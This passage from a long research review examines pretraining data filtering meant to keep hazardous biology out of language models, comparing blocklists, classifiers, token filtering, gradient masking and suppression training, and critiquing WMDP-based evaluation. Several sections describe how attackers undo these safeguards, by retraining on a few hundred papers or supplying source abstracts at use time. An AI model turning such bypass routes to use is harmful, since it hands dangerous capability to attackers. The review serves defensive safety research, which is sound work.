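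Another approach is to decide how much text the developer is willing to lose. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) tested increasingly strict keyword lists on a collection of COVID-19 research papers. A list of medium strictness kept most of the papers, and the researchers recommended choosing a level according to the acceptable loss of coverage and the need to limit exposure to dual-use material. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to estimate how much harm a missed document would do. But a limit on lost text doesn't show how much safety the filter adds, because a filter that removes 5% of the text could remove most of the hazardous material or very little of it.

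To find out, a developer would have to train models on data filtered at different thresholds and compare their results on knowledge benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues released the model filtered at 0.5 but reported no benchmark results for it. Their paper therefore does not show whether removing the 2.6 million annealing documents that scored between 0.0105 and 0.5 affected safety. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to keep models from learning about medicine, also does not establish how much classifier quality matters.

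A higher classifier score does not necessarily mean that a model learns more from a document. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues trained finished models on 80,000 of the highest-scoring annealing documents, and trained other copies on the same amount of text from WMDP's source papers. The papers raised the models' WMDP scores noticeably more. This was a demanding comparison because the questions came from those papers, but it suggests that the classifier's score is only a rough guide to a document's measured effect.

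The best threshold may also change with the size of the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. If that pattern continued, developers of larger models might need to remove less text for the same effect. But a far more capable model might learn more from the few documents that remained, and the experiments were too small to settle the question.

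### Proxy knowledge and general ability

In their main comparison, O'Brien and colleagues tested five models trained in the same way on differently filtered data. They measured proxy knowledge with two tests. The first was a multiple-choice test that left out questions other models could answer from the options alone. The second was a "cloze" test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

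The general average combines MMLU, two common-sense tests, and LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. "Both stages" means the blocklist followed by the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105.

| Filter on main corpus | Filter on annealing data | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
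| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist only | Both stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Both stages | Blocklist only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Every filter greatly reduced proxy knowledge. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze test and 9 to 12 points better than guessing on multiple choice. Averaged over the two tests, filtering removed 59% to 67% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Filtering removed about a third in Anthropic's experiment, which used different models and questions. The filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one after the relearning attacks described earlier.

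The results do not show which filter was safest. The average proxy scores of the four filtered models differ by only about one point, while each score has a margin of error of about three points because the two tests have only about 900 and 1,100 questions. Each combination was also trained only once. The classifier kept nearly half of the annealing documents that the blocklist had flagged, and models trained with some of those documents restored showed no clear increase in proxy knowledge.

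The evidence that the classifier protected general knowledge is slightly better. The two models with blocklist-only annealing had the lowest MMLU scores, at about 43.2%, which is 1.7 points below the unfiltered model. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference, but random variation between training runs could.

The higher general averages do not mean that filtering improved the models. The third model in the table gained 7 points on LAMBADA and changed by less than half a point on each of the other three tests. LAMBADA scores also varied for reasons unrelated to biology. The unfiltered model scored 47.08% in this comparison but 51.87% in another part of the paper, and its score rose to 61.58% after extra training on multiple-choice questions.

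The team's choice of replacement documents also helped to protect the model's general ability. In the blocklist-then-both-stages version, the team replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so the model was trained on about as much science as before. A developer who replaced the same documents with ordinary web pages might get worse results.

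### Why the team preferred to remove too much

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately made their filters too broad so that they would miss as little hazardous text as possible. This would do little harm to general performance if most harmless documents had many substitutes in the corpus, and the benchmark results seemed to support this. In a summary of the work, they wrote that they were surprised by how little general performance suffered when the blocklist removed almost a tenth of the data. This led them to think that removing too little was a more common concern than removing too much.

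The filter was broad even with the classifier. The removed documents that the team published include a news article about oil prices and the Omicron variant, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. The team suspected that translation exercises confused the classifier because it was trained only on English text.

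Removing one page about a basketball tournament would hardly affect a benchmark, and few users would notice. But the filter also removed papers on Crohn's disease and on patients with hepatitis B, and biomedical research was common among the documents the team sampled. The general tests contain few questions on such subjects, and the team left virology out of its separate biology test because it overlapped with WMDP. The results are therefore good evidence that filtering did little harm to unrelated knowledge, but much weaker evidence about how far it made the model less useful to a doctor or a vaccine researcher.

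The argument for broad removal also depends on having enough replacement text. O'Brien's team had enough documents to replace nearly everything it removed, and had to repeat only a small part of the corpus when training its filtered models. A developer that already uses almost all the good medical writing it can find would have fewer replacements.

O'Brien (2026), one of the paper's two lead authors, later wrote in a forum post that he worried it had made filtering look too promising, since attackers can still supply the missing information themselves. He thought aggressive filtering might work for a time but would fail as models became more capable.

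O'Brien and colleagues expected that better filters could work at least as well while removing far less text, and they called this a tractable engineering problem. Deciding which text to filter out is a separate problem. They wrote that they did "not confront this challenge" and used performance on WMDP's biology questions as their target.

That choice affects every number the pipeline produced, because the team used WMDP's labels to select blocklist terms, set the 40% rule, refine Llama's instructions and train the classifier. Another developer could reuse the code with different labels but would have to measure precision and recall again and might need a different threshold.

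## Handling ambiguous dual-use text

Suppose a classifier scores a 30-page review of vaccine research just above the threshold because two paragraphs describe how researchers adapted a virus to a new host. Deleting the review would remove 29 pages of ordinary immunology from the training data, while keeping it would let the model learn from the two paragraphs. The developer could instead remove only those paragraphs, store what the model learns from them in a part of the network that they later switch off, train the model to predict such text badly, or reserve the text for users with a good reason to need it.

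Which of these options makes sense depends on why the document is ambiguous. Removing paragraphs works if the hazardous material is all in one place. It doesn't help if the same sentence is equally useful to a vaccine maker and an attacker, or if the classifier scored the document wrongly.

### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested filtering at the finest possible level, single tokens. They had some reason to think that short passages matter, because GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents but picked up basic French from phrases scattered through them.

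Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. They based their definition of "medical" mainly on the topics in three medical exam benchmarks. It included symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and immunology, but excluded public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and childcare. Under this definition, a token filter would remove most of the vaccine review, so finer filtering preserves harmless text only if the definition is also narrow.

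Labelling individual tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One language model described each feature and another picked out the medical ones. After the researchers discarded those with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above average). Neighbouring tokens were also counted if they activated at least one feature at all, and the program repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. This was meant to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not only the word "catheter".

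This was too slow for a whole corpus, so the researchers used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of a token. It needs both sides because a word like "virus" might refer to a disease or a computer program.

They then tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token but gets no training in predicting it. If mᵢ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others, training minimises

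L = −Σ mᵢ × log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it).

The model can still learn a little about the flagged words this way, because it uses them as context for predicting the words that follow. The other variant, removal, replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. This keeps the flagged words out of the model's input, but the model has to learn from incomplete sentences.

In the study's corpus of educational web pages, a document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing them whole would have discarded as much non-medical text as medical text. Medical tokens also appeared outside those documents. In about 40% of all documents, some tokens were medical, but no more than 10% of them. Some of these are probably false positives, since a classifier that makes occasional mistakes will flag a few words in almost any long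 document.

### What token filtering achieved

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they tested filtering thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. When token filtering and document filtering worsened prediction of medical text equally, token filtering worsened prediction of biology text less.

They expressed the size of the effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute C reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with a smaller amount C₀, then

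slowdown = C / C₀.

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model given one seven-thousandth of the training. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is less reliable than it looks. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the 1.8-billion-parameter model used about 900 times as much as the 61-million-parameter one. A 7,000-fold slowdown is outside that range and seems to depend on extending the trend line to models smaller than any in the series. Measuring loss on medical text also makes the method look better than it is, because that loss is exactly what the filter interferes with.

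The other tests are more convincing because they measure something a user would notice. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores held up on subjects outside biology and medicine, and token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. On common health questions, the models trained with token filtering gave correct answers far less often than the unfiltered model (the paper reports both a 10-fold and a 20-fold drop). One of these models' answers attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and another's explained the difference between a cold and Covid in terms of air temperature.

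These answers were fluent but wrong. If an ordinary user asks about a filtered subject, a developer would want the model to decline instead. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

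This differs from the results on toxic text, where filtering sometimes made models harder to correct. The researchers suggest that a model can easily tell words it was trained on from words it wasn't, whereas toxic text is made of familiar words arranged in unpleasant ways. The same explanation implies that a developer who filtered both weapons-related and ordinary virology might find it hard to make the model refuse questions about the first but discuss the second. Consistent with this, small models trained with token filtering were noticeably worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease.

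### When the token labels are wrong

The best token classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels 11% of the time. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random before training. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r is the share of decisions flipped, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

When a is 0.89, flipping 5% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, while further errors did progressively less additional harm. This sensitivity to the first few errors is a problem for subjects on which experts disagree.

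The researchers found that lowering the threshold to remove far more text partly solves the problem. An inaccurate classifier that removes most of the corpus's medical text will also remove a lot of biology, but a large enough model can learn biology from what is left. In their experiments with models up to 521 million parameters, heavier filtering moved the results towards poor performance on medicine and good performance on general knowledge as the models grew, but it also made every model somewhat worse at everything. A developer with plenty of computing power and text might accept that loss.

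When the researchers trained token classifiers by giving every token the label of its sentence, or even of its whole document, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. This matters for CBRN because experts can label documents, if slowly, but are unlikely to be paid to label individual words. However, developers should expect labelling errors that are more damaging than random flips or coarse labels. If every labeller overlooks the same kind of hazardous passage, a classifier has no correct examples of it to learn from.

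### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, assumed that labels would contain errors. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, leaves all the text in the corpus but controls which parameters learn from it. They reserved a small group of parameters in each layer for the unwanted subject. In their larger experiment, this group consisted of one of 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 units in the layer's other main component.

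During training, the label on a document decides what it can change.

| Label | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Clearly the unwanted subject | The document changes only the reserved parameters |
| Clearly harmless | The model has to manage with the reserved parameters set to zero |
| Unsure | The document can change any parameter |

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good, and most of the unwanted knowledge goes with them.

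The vaccine review would go in the "unsure" group, so the developer would not have to classify it. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, a passage on the unwanted subject should draw mainly on them, so training on it should mainly change them, even without a label. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly unlabelled text affected each group of parameters. They found the pattern they had hoped for, though it was clearer for the reserved parameters than for the others.

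The researchers first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and deliberately leaving some of it unlabelled. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers zeroed the reserved parameters, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the missed text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas all of it would have leaked with a filter. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

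The method also made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through its training. When the researchers varied how much Spanish the classifier missed and how much English it wrongly flagged, filtering usually gave better English and Selective Gradient Masking usually removed more Spanish. Selective Gradient Masking had the greatest advantage when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. If the classifier caught all the Spanish, filtering removed it just as well.

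The second test is more relevant because Spanish is as easy to recognise as Korean was in the distillation experiment. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They used Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, which assign each article one subject, so articles labelled medicine or chemistry were bound to contain a good deal of biology. They compared the method with a narrow filter that removed only biology articles and a broad one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

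The table gives the share of training compute that an ordinary model could have saved while predicting each kind of text just as well. A negative figure means it would have needed more compute.

| Text | Selective Gradient Masking | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Everything else | 5% | −10% | −15% |

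The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on everything else because they spent the same amount of training on fewer subjects.

As Shilov and colleagues emphasise, their masking method removed more biology than the broad filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects. But the narrow filter kept far more of those subjects and still removed most of the biology. A developer worried mainly about losing medicine might reasonably choose the narrow filter, while one who thought the last few per cent of biology contained the danger would choose masking. The researchers could not test whether the danger lay there, because their models were too small for WMDP questions and they measured only how well the models predicted text.

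Selective Gradient Masking and data filtering would be about equally hard for an attacker to undo. The researchers retrained each model on biology text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 92 million tokens after Selective Gradient Masking, 92 million after the broad filter and 85 million after the narrow filter. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through unlearning needed only 13 million.

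### Training against the text

A document that a filter removes normally plays no further part in training. In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi put some of the removed documents to use as examples of what the model should predict badly. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the corpus, and trained on the rest in the usual way. After every 50 ordinary steps they took one step in the opposite direction on documents from the most medical 5%. If θ stands for the model's parameters and η for the size of a step, an ordinary step is

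θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on kept text)

and a suppression step is

θ ← θ + c × η × (gradient of the loss on removed text).

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the plus sign makes the model worse at predicting the removed text. The constant c sets how strongly the developer pushes the model in that direction. These formulas leave out the details of the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into steps, but the researchers had to keep separate running records for the two kinds of step. With shared records, the model's performance on biology fell far more, and most of the extra medical ignorance disappeared within a few steps of retraining.

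The table shows their largest models, which have about a billion parameters. The first column of figures is the amount of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Rise in loss on medical questions | Rise in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1.27 | 0.44 |
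| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone, but only three times as much in the smallest models. At this size, DETER also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than token filtering did.

Still, 2.09 million tokens is only a few hundred research papers, which anyone could download in an afternoon. Glarou and Jaggi say that every method failed within the range of attacks they tried. When they kept retraining the largest models past that point and tested them on medical questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering disappeared.

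These amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens of biology text that O'Brien's filtered models withstood. Much of the gap is probably because one team measured how well models predict medical papers, while O'Brien's team measured how well they answer questions. A model can quickly improve its predictions by learning the vocabulary and layout of medical abstracts, but it needs the facts to answer questions. The models, subjects and filters also differed.

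Token filtering looked weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's paper than in Rathi and Radford's. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that undoing token filtering in their largest models took about nine times as much text as undoing document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found that it took about twice as much, in models a little over half that size and with a different filtering rate. Both papers found token filtering harder to undo, but a developer should not count on either number.

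Each classifier error in DETER has two effects. If the classifier misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as usual, and the document is also missing from the set the model is trained against. If the classifier wrongly gives a very high score to a harmless document, such as a good immunology textbook, the model no longer learns from that document and is then trained against it.

For that reason, the vaccine review should stay out of the suppression set. The experiment's two cut-offs already allow for this, since the researchers removed documents between the top 5% and the top 20% but did not use them for suppression. They also tried suppressing only the medical tokens within documents, using small models. This reduced biology performance less but made the models easier to retrain. The experiments do not show how quickly the double harm grows as a classifier gets worse.

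### Giving the text back at the time of use

Some text remains ambiguous however finely a developer divides it, because the danger depends on who reads it. A vaccine laboratory may need the two paragraphs on adapting a virus. One solution is to train the model without them and supply them only to people who should have them.

This works only if a filtered model can understand text on a subject it wasn't trained on. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with an "open-book" exam. They used a language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in WMDP's forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts, as expected, but did well with them.

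This result is discouraging for security because it confirms that an attacker can get round the filter by pasting in a paper or letting the model search for one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in such cases the attacker could have used the search tool directly, so the model may add little. That seems right for looking up one fact, but it is less reassuring for a model that reads fifty papers and works out which of them conflict.

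The exam tested only whether the filtered model could find an answer in an abstract, which shows very little about whether it could plan an experiment from a stack of papers. The model may therefore be less useful than the exam suggests, both to an attacker with documents and to a vaccine laboratory.

The team also tried circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. This stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts. But none of the defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model on biology and supplied the abstracts. A developer who wants some users to be able to supply such text for the model to use would have to give those users a version without circuit breaking.

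The open-book result is useful to developers who run a model on their own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could connect the model to a database of dual-use documents only for trusted users. The developer can correct the database in minutes, add a paper published yesterday, or cut off a user who abuses it, none of which is possible with knowledge stored in a model's weights. A developer has no such control over a model whose weights it has released.

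### Training a second model for vetted users

A developer could also train a copy of the filtered model further on the removed text and offer that copy to approved scientists. Rathi and Radford argue that this would be fairly cheap for a developer, because filtering has most of its effect early in training. Filtering was about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training. But they did not train such a copy, and in the delay experiment the model saw the medical text at the start of training rather than at the end.

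Methods such as DETER aim to make a subject hard for a model to relearn, which also makes it harder for the developer to restore. A developer has far more data and computing power than most attackers, so the extra training may be manageable, but the better a filter resists attack, the more of both restoration is likely to need.

Selective Gradient Masking could in principle avoid the extra training. One training run produces a model with reserved parameters for approved users, and setting those parameters to zero produces the version for everyone else. Shilov and colleagues found that their standard settings were unsuitable for this because, even with its reserved parameters in place, the model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. They reduced this compute penalty to 30% by reserving more parameters and relaxing the masking. The version for everyone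 else then had an 88% penalty, compared with about 95% for filtering. Vetted biologists would therefore get a model that is somewhat weak in biology, and the public version would be slightly better at biology than a filtered model.

### Who gets access, and to what

Both arrangements need a way to decide whom to trust. *Know your scientist*, a proposal for AI tools in biology, would have researchers apply for access through their own institution. The institution would confirm their identity and vouch for their work, and the company running the tool would keep a list of institutions it trusts. Small firms without a biosafety committee could find an established institution to sponsor them.

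Under this approach, the company checks who a scientist is and what their project is for, which an employer can usually confirm, instead of trying to judge the scientist's intentions, which nobody can do reliably. This would help against impostors and resellers, but not against a state weapons programme whose own institutes vouch for its staff. It would also favour universities in countries the company already knows well.

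Access controls can also apply to the data before any developer trains on them. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* includes secure, tiered data-sharing among its case studies, and notes that AI models for biology need large amounts of accurate, laboratory-tested data, which take a lot of work to produce. Whoever produces such a dataset can still decide who receives it, so access controls are more practical for new laboratory data than for the vaccine review, which is already on the web.

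The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, excluded viruses that can infect human cells from its training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. The exclusion therefore had its intended effect, but it also made the model less useful to vaccine researchers. Deciding what to exclude was unusually straightforward because a curator can sort genomes by species without having to judge an author's wording.

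*Responsible AI in biotechnology* adds that people have fine-tuned open models of this kind on the withheld data, which can undo the precaution. It also describes proposals to restrict access to future pathogen genomes, and the objections to them. The World Health Organization regards sharing these genomes as crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Some experts doubt that withholding them would achieve much, because methods for designing biological agents often rely on unrelated or widely available data. If they are right, tiers based on how dangerous a pathogen is would protect the wrong datasets.

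### The dispute over precision

All these methods assume that a developer can remove dangerous knowledge without losing too much related knowledge. People who work on safeguards at Anthropic have publicly doubted this for chemical and biological weapons. They said that removing only text directly about weapons had fairly small effects on what models could do, and that removing enough to matter would probably have taken out so much biology and chemistry that the models became poor scientific assistants. They also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools.

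O'Brien replied in an online discussion that he welcomed the account but wanted much more detail before drawing conclusions. He asked how much knowledge of neighbouring subjects the models had lost, whether the filter was a simple blocklist or something more careful, and whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, as his own team had done. He also asked whether the tests were exam questions or practical tasks, and whether the company had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

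Without answers to these questions, the sceptical account is a report from experienced people that others cannot check, though it fits the modest effect in Anthropic's published experiment. O'Brien's evidence is public, but it consists mainly of multiple-choice scores from a model far weaker than the ones Anthropic sells. A filter could separate college biology from WMDP's questions and still fail to separate vaccine design from weapons design, where the knowledge overlaps much more.

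O'Brien argues more persuasively that if only a small number of scientists need advanced dual-use biology, a developer can filter broadly for the general public and train a second model for registered specialists. The filter can then be much less precise. The drawbacks are that specialists have to be registered, and that the public model is worse for a student or doctor who turns out to need something the filter just excludes.

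Another objection is that filtering is redundant in a closed model. The developer needs a monitor to stop the model from looking up what it does not know, and a monitor good enough for that could also block dangerous answers from an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford's partial answer, which they have not tested, is that a model lacking the knowledge would have to work through the problem at length in its written reasoning, which gives a monitor more to catch.

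The table matches the choices to the kinds of ambiguity they suit.

| Why the text is ambiguous | Suitable choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A few hazardous passages in a harmless document | Remove the tokens | Needs a narrow definition and accurate labels |
| The classifier is unsure, or probably misses a lot | Selective Gradient Masking | Costs general ability; tested only on very small models |
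| Borderline, but the corpus has many harmless substitutes | Delete the document and replace it with related text | Loses rare details that specialists may want |
| Hazardous in most hands, needed by a few specialists | Supply it to approved users from a database, or train a second model | Someone has to vet the users; unsuitable for open-weight release |
| New laboratory data that could serve either purpose | Tiered access to the data | Slows research; useless once the data are public |
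| Useful to almost everyone, such as a warning about household chemicals | Keep it and rely on later safeguards | The model learns the hazard |
| Any of the above | Do not train against it, as DETER does with its highest-scoring documents | Gives up some resistance to retraining |

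## Checking whether the filter removed the right text

Whichever filtering method a developer chooses, someone has to check the result. They can read samples of the text, test what the trained model knows, and tally which topics and people have disappeared from the data. Any of these checks can miss problems with a bad filter, and some can wrongly suggest problems with a good one.

### Reading removed and kept text

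The easiest check is to read a random sample of the removed documents. If 50 out of 200 are hazardous, precision is about 25%, give or take 6 points. That average can hide large differences between sources. Most of the annealing documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed were scientific papers. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, most of the removed documents they looked at were probably false alarms. The team published two random documents from each of six sources, which is enough to show what kinds of mistakes the filter makes but not how often.

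Kept text is harder to check because hazardous documents are so rare in it. Suppose a reviewer reads n kept documents and finds nothing hazardous. The largest hazardous share p that fits this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A reviewer could spend weeks reading 3,000 documents that passed the filter and find nothing hazardous, yet 0.1% of all those that passed could still be hazardous. O'Brien's blocklist left about 375 million web pages in the main corpus, so 0.1% would be 375,000 pages.

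A reviewer can improve the odds of finding text the filter missed by concentrating on likely misses, such as pages with exactly one blocklist term or a classifier score just below the threshold. The sample should still include some random pages, to find dangerous explanations written in plain language. A developer could also plant test documents, such as proxy knowledge rewritten as forum posts in several languages, and count how many the filter catches.

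O'Brien and colleagues inferred that recall on the real corpus was high enough, without measuring it, because the filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the target knowledge. This inference is reliable only if the questions test that knowledge well.

### Guessing the answers to WMDP

A model can score above chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing the answers. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. People who write exam questions tend to make the correct answer longer because they add detail to make sure it is right.

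The team then gave three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. One, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly had no training data from after December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so it had probably not memorised the answers. All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). Independent random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions.

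O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of the test. The first drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868.

| Filter | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Blocklist only | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for annealing data | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Guessable questions can make a filter look weaker than it is, because a model without the relevant knowledge can still answer them correctly. The model in the bottom row kept 58% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on the full test and 49% on the corrected version.

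The filtered models also did much worse than the unfiltered one on the guessable questions, which suggests that guessing the answers takes some knowledge of biology. One of these questions asks what a certain enzyme does in flu viruses. Only one of the four options describes how flu viruses copy themselves, so anyone who knows some virology can choose it without reading the question. Dropping the guessable questions therefore removes some that do test knowledge.

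The second version is the cloze test. The program gives the model a question with one possible answer at a time and calculates how probable the model finds each answer's text:

score(answer) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | the question and the answer's earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with the option "Both A and C", and kept 1,076. Even the unfiltered model scored only 36% on this version, so there was little knowledge for a filter to remove.

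The scoring method can also change the result of an attack. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes retraining attacks on unlearned models. Retraining restored a model's original performance when the researchers scored it by which letter it preferred (A, B, C or D), but performance did not recover in the same way when they scored it by the probability of the answer's text. A reviewer who saw only one of these results could be confident that the knowledge was still there or that it was gone, depending on the scoring method. The paper's example question, from WMDP's biology set, asks which animal "the study" used to assess kidney failure, without saying which study.

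WMDP's cybersecurity questions may have a similar flaw. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of them after an attack meant to restore what a model had unlearned. The model improved on 21 questions, and the correct answer was the longest in 11 of those, compared with only 1 of the other 7. The sample is too small to prove much, but some of the apparent recovery may have come from the model relearning to choose long answers.

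A filtered model could also do badly because it had less practice with multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues ruled this out fairly well by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 100,000 further multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them barely changed.

### When the filter and the test share a source

O'Brien's team built its filter mainly from WMDP's forget set and then tested the filtered models on WMDP's questions. The team's open-book exam and retraining attacks also used papers from the forget set.

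The low scores are therefore good evidence that the filtered models lack much of the knowledge in those papers, but they reveal little about whether the models know hazardous biology that was never collected for WMDP.

Sharing a source can also make a good filter score badly. *SHRED* suggests that many of WMDP's cybersecurity questions draw on knowledge from outside the forget set. If so, a filter could follow its definition perfectly and still fail the test.

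One way to avoid this circularity is to build the filter without the papers for one of WMDP's six biology categories, then test the model on that category. If the model's score still falls, the filter has learned something more general than the content of the papers used to build it. For a more demanding check, another organisation could write the test questions without seeing the developer's labels.

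### Testing the nearest legitimate knowledge

A filter that removed all of biology would pass every test described so far, so a reviewer also has to test what the model should have kept. O'Brien and colleagues used two groups of MMLU subjects, one with 53 of the 57 subjects and no biology, and the other with high-school and college biology. Neither group included virology or medical genetics, where a biology filter is most likely to damage the model's knowledge.

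A more informative set of tests would cover subjects increasingly close to the target, for example college biology, then immunology, then the virology a public-health laboratory needs, and finally the proxy questions. A precise filter should have little effect until the last step.

The tests on subjects near the target also have to be large enough to detect a loss. With 150 questions, a score of around 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a 5-point loss in immunology could easily be missed and reported as "no significant loss".

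### Topics and people removed out of proportion

Benchmarks are little help in finding out which subjects and people appear less often after filtering. Researchers first studied this problem in filters for offensive language. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed every page containing a word from a blocklist that included "sex". The list came from a search engine, which had used it to keep rude words out of its automatic suggestions.

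In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They sorted the excluded pages by topic and checked whether the list had removed too many pages that mention minorities or use English dialects other than those of white speakers. The filtering was associated with a drop in terms for groups that face discrimination. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu and colleagues, 2021) and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl and colleagues, 2021) raised related concerns about making models less toxic.

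Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each, found the people named in them who had an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions of these people each filter would remove. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

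| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
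| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters target harmful text. Three of them removed women up to four times as often as men. The Perspective classifier removed the groups at almost equal rates, and the HateBase list removed Western women slightly less often than post-colonial men. Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that these five filters always remove women at a higher rate than men is therefore slightly too strong.

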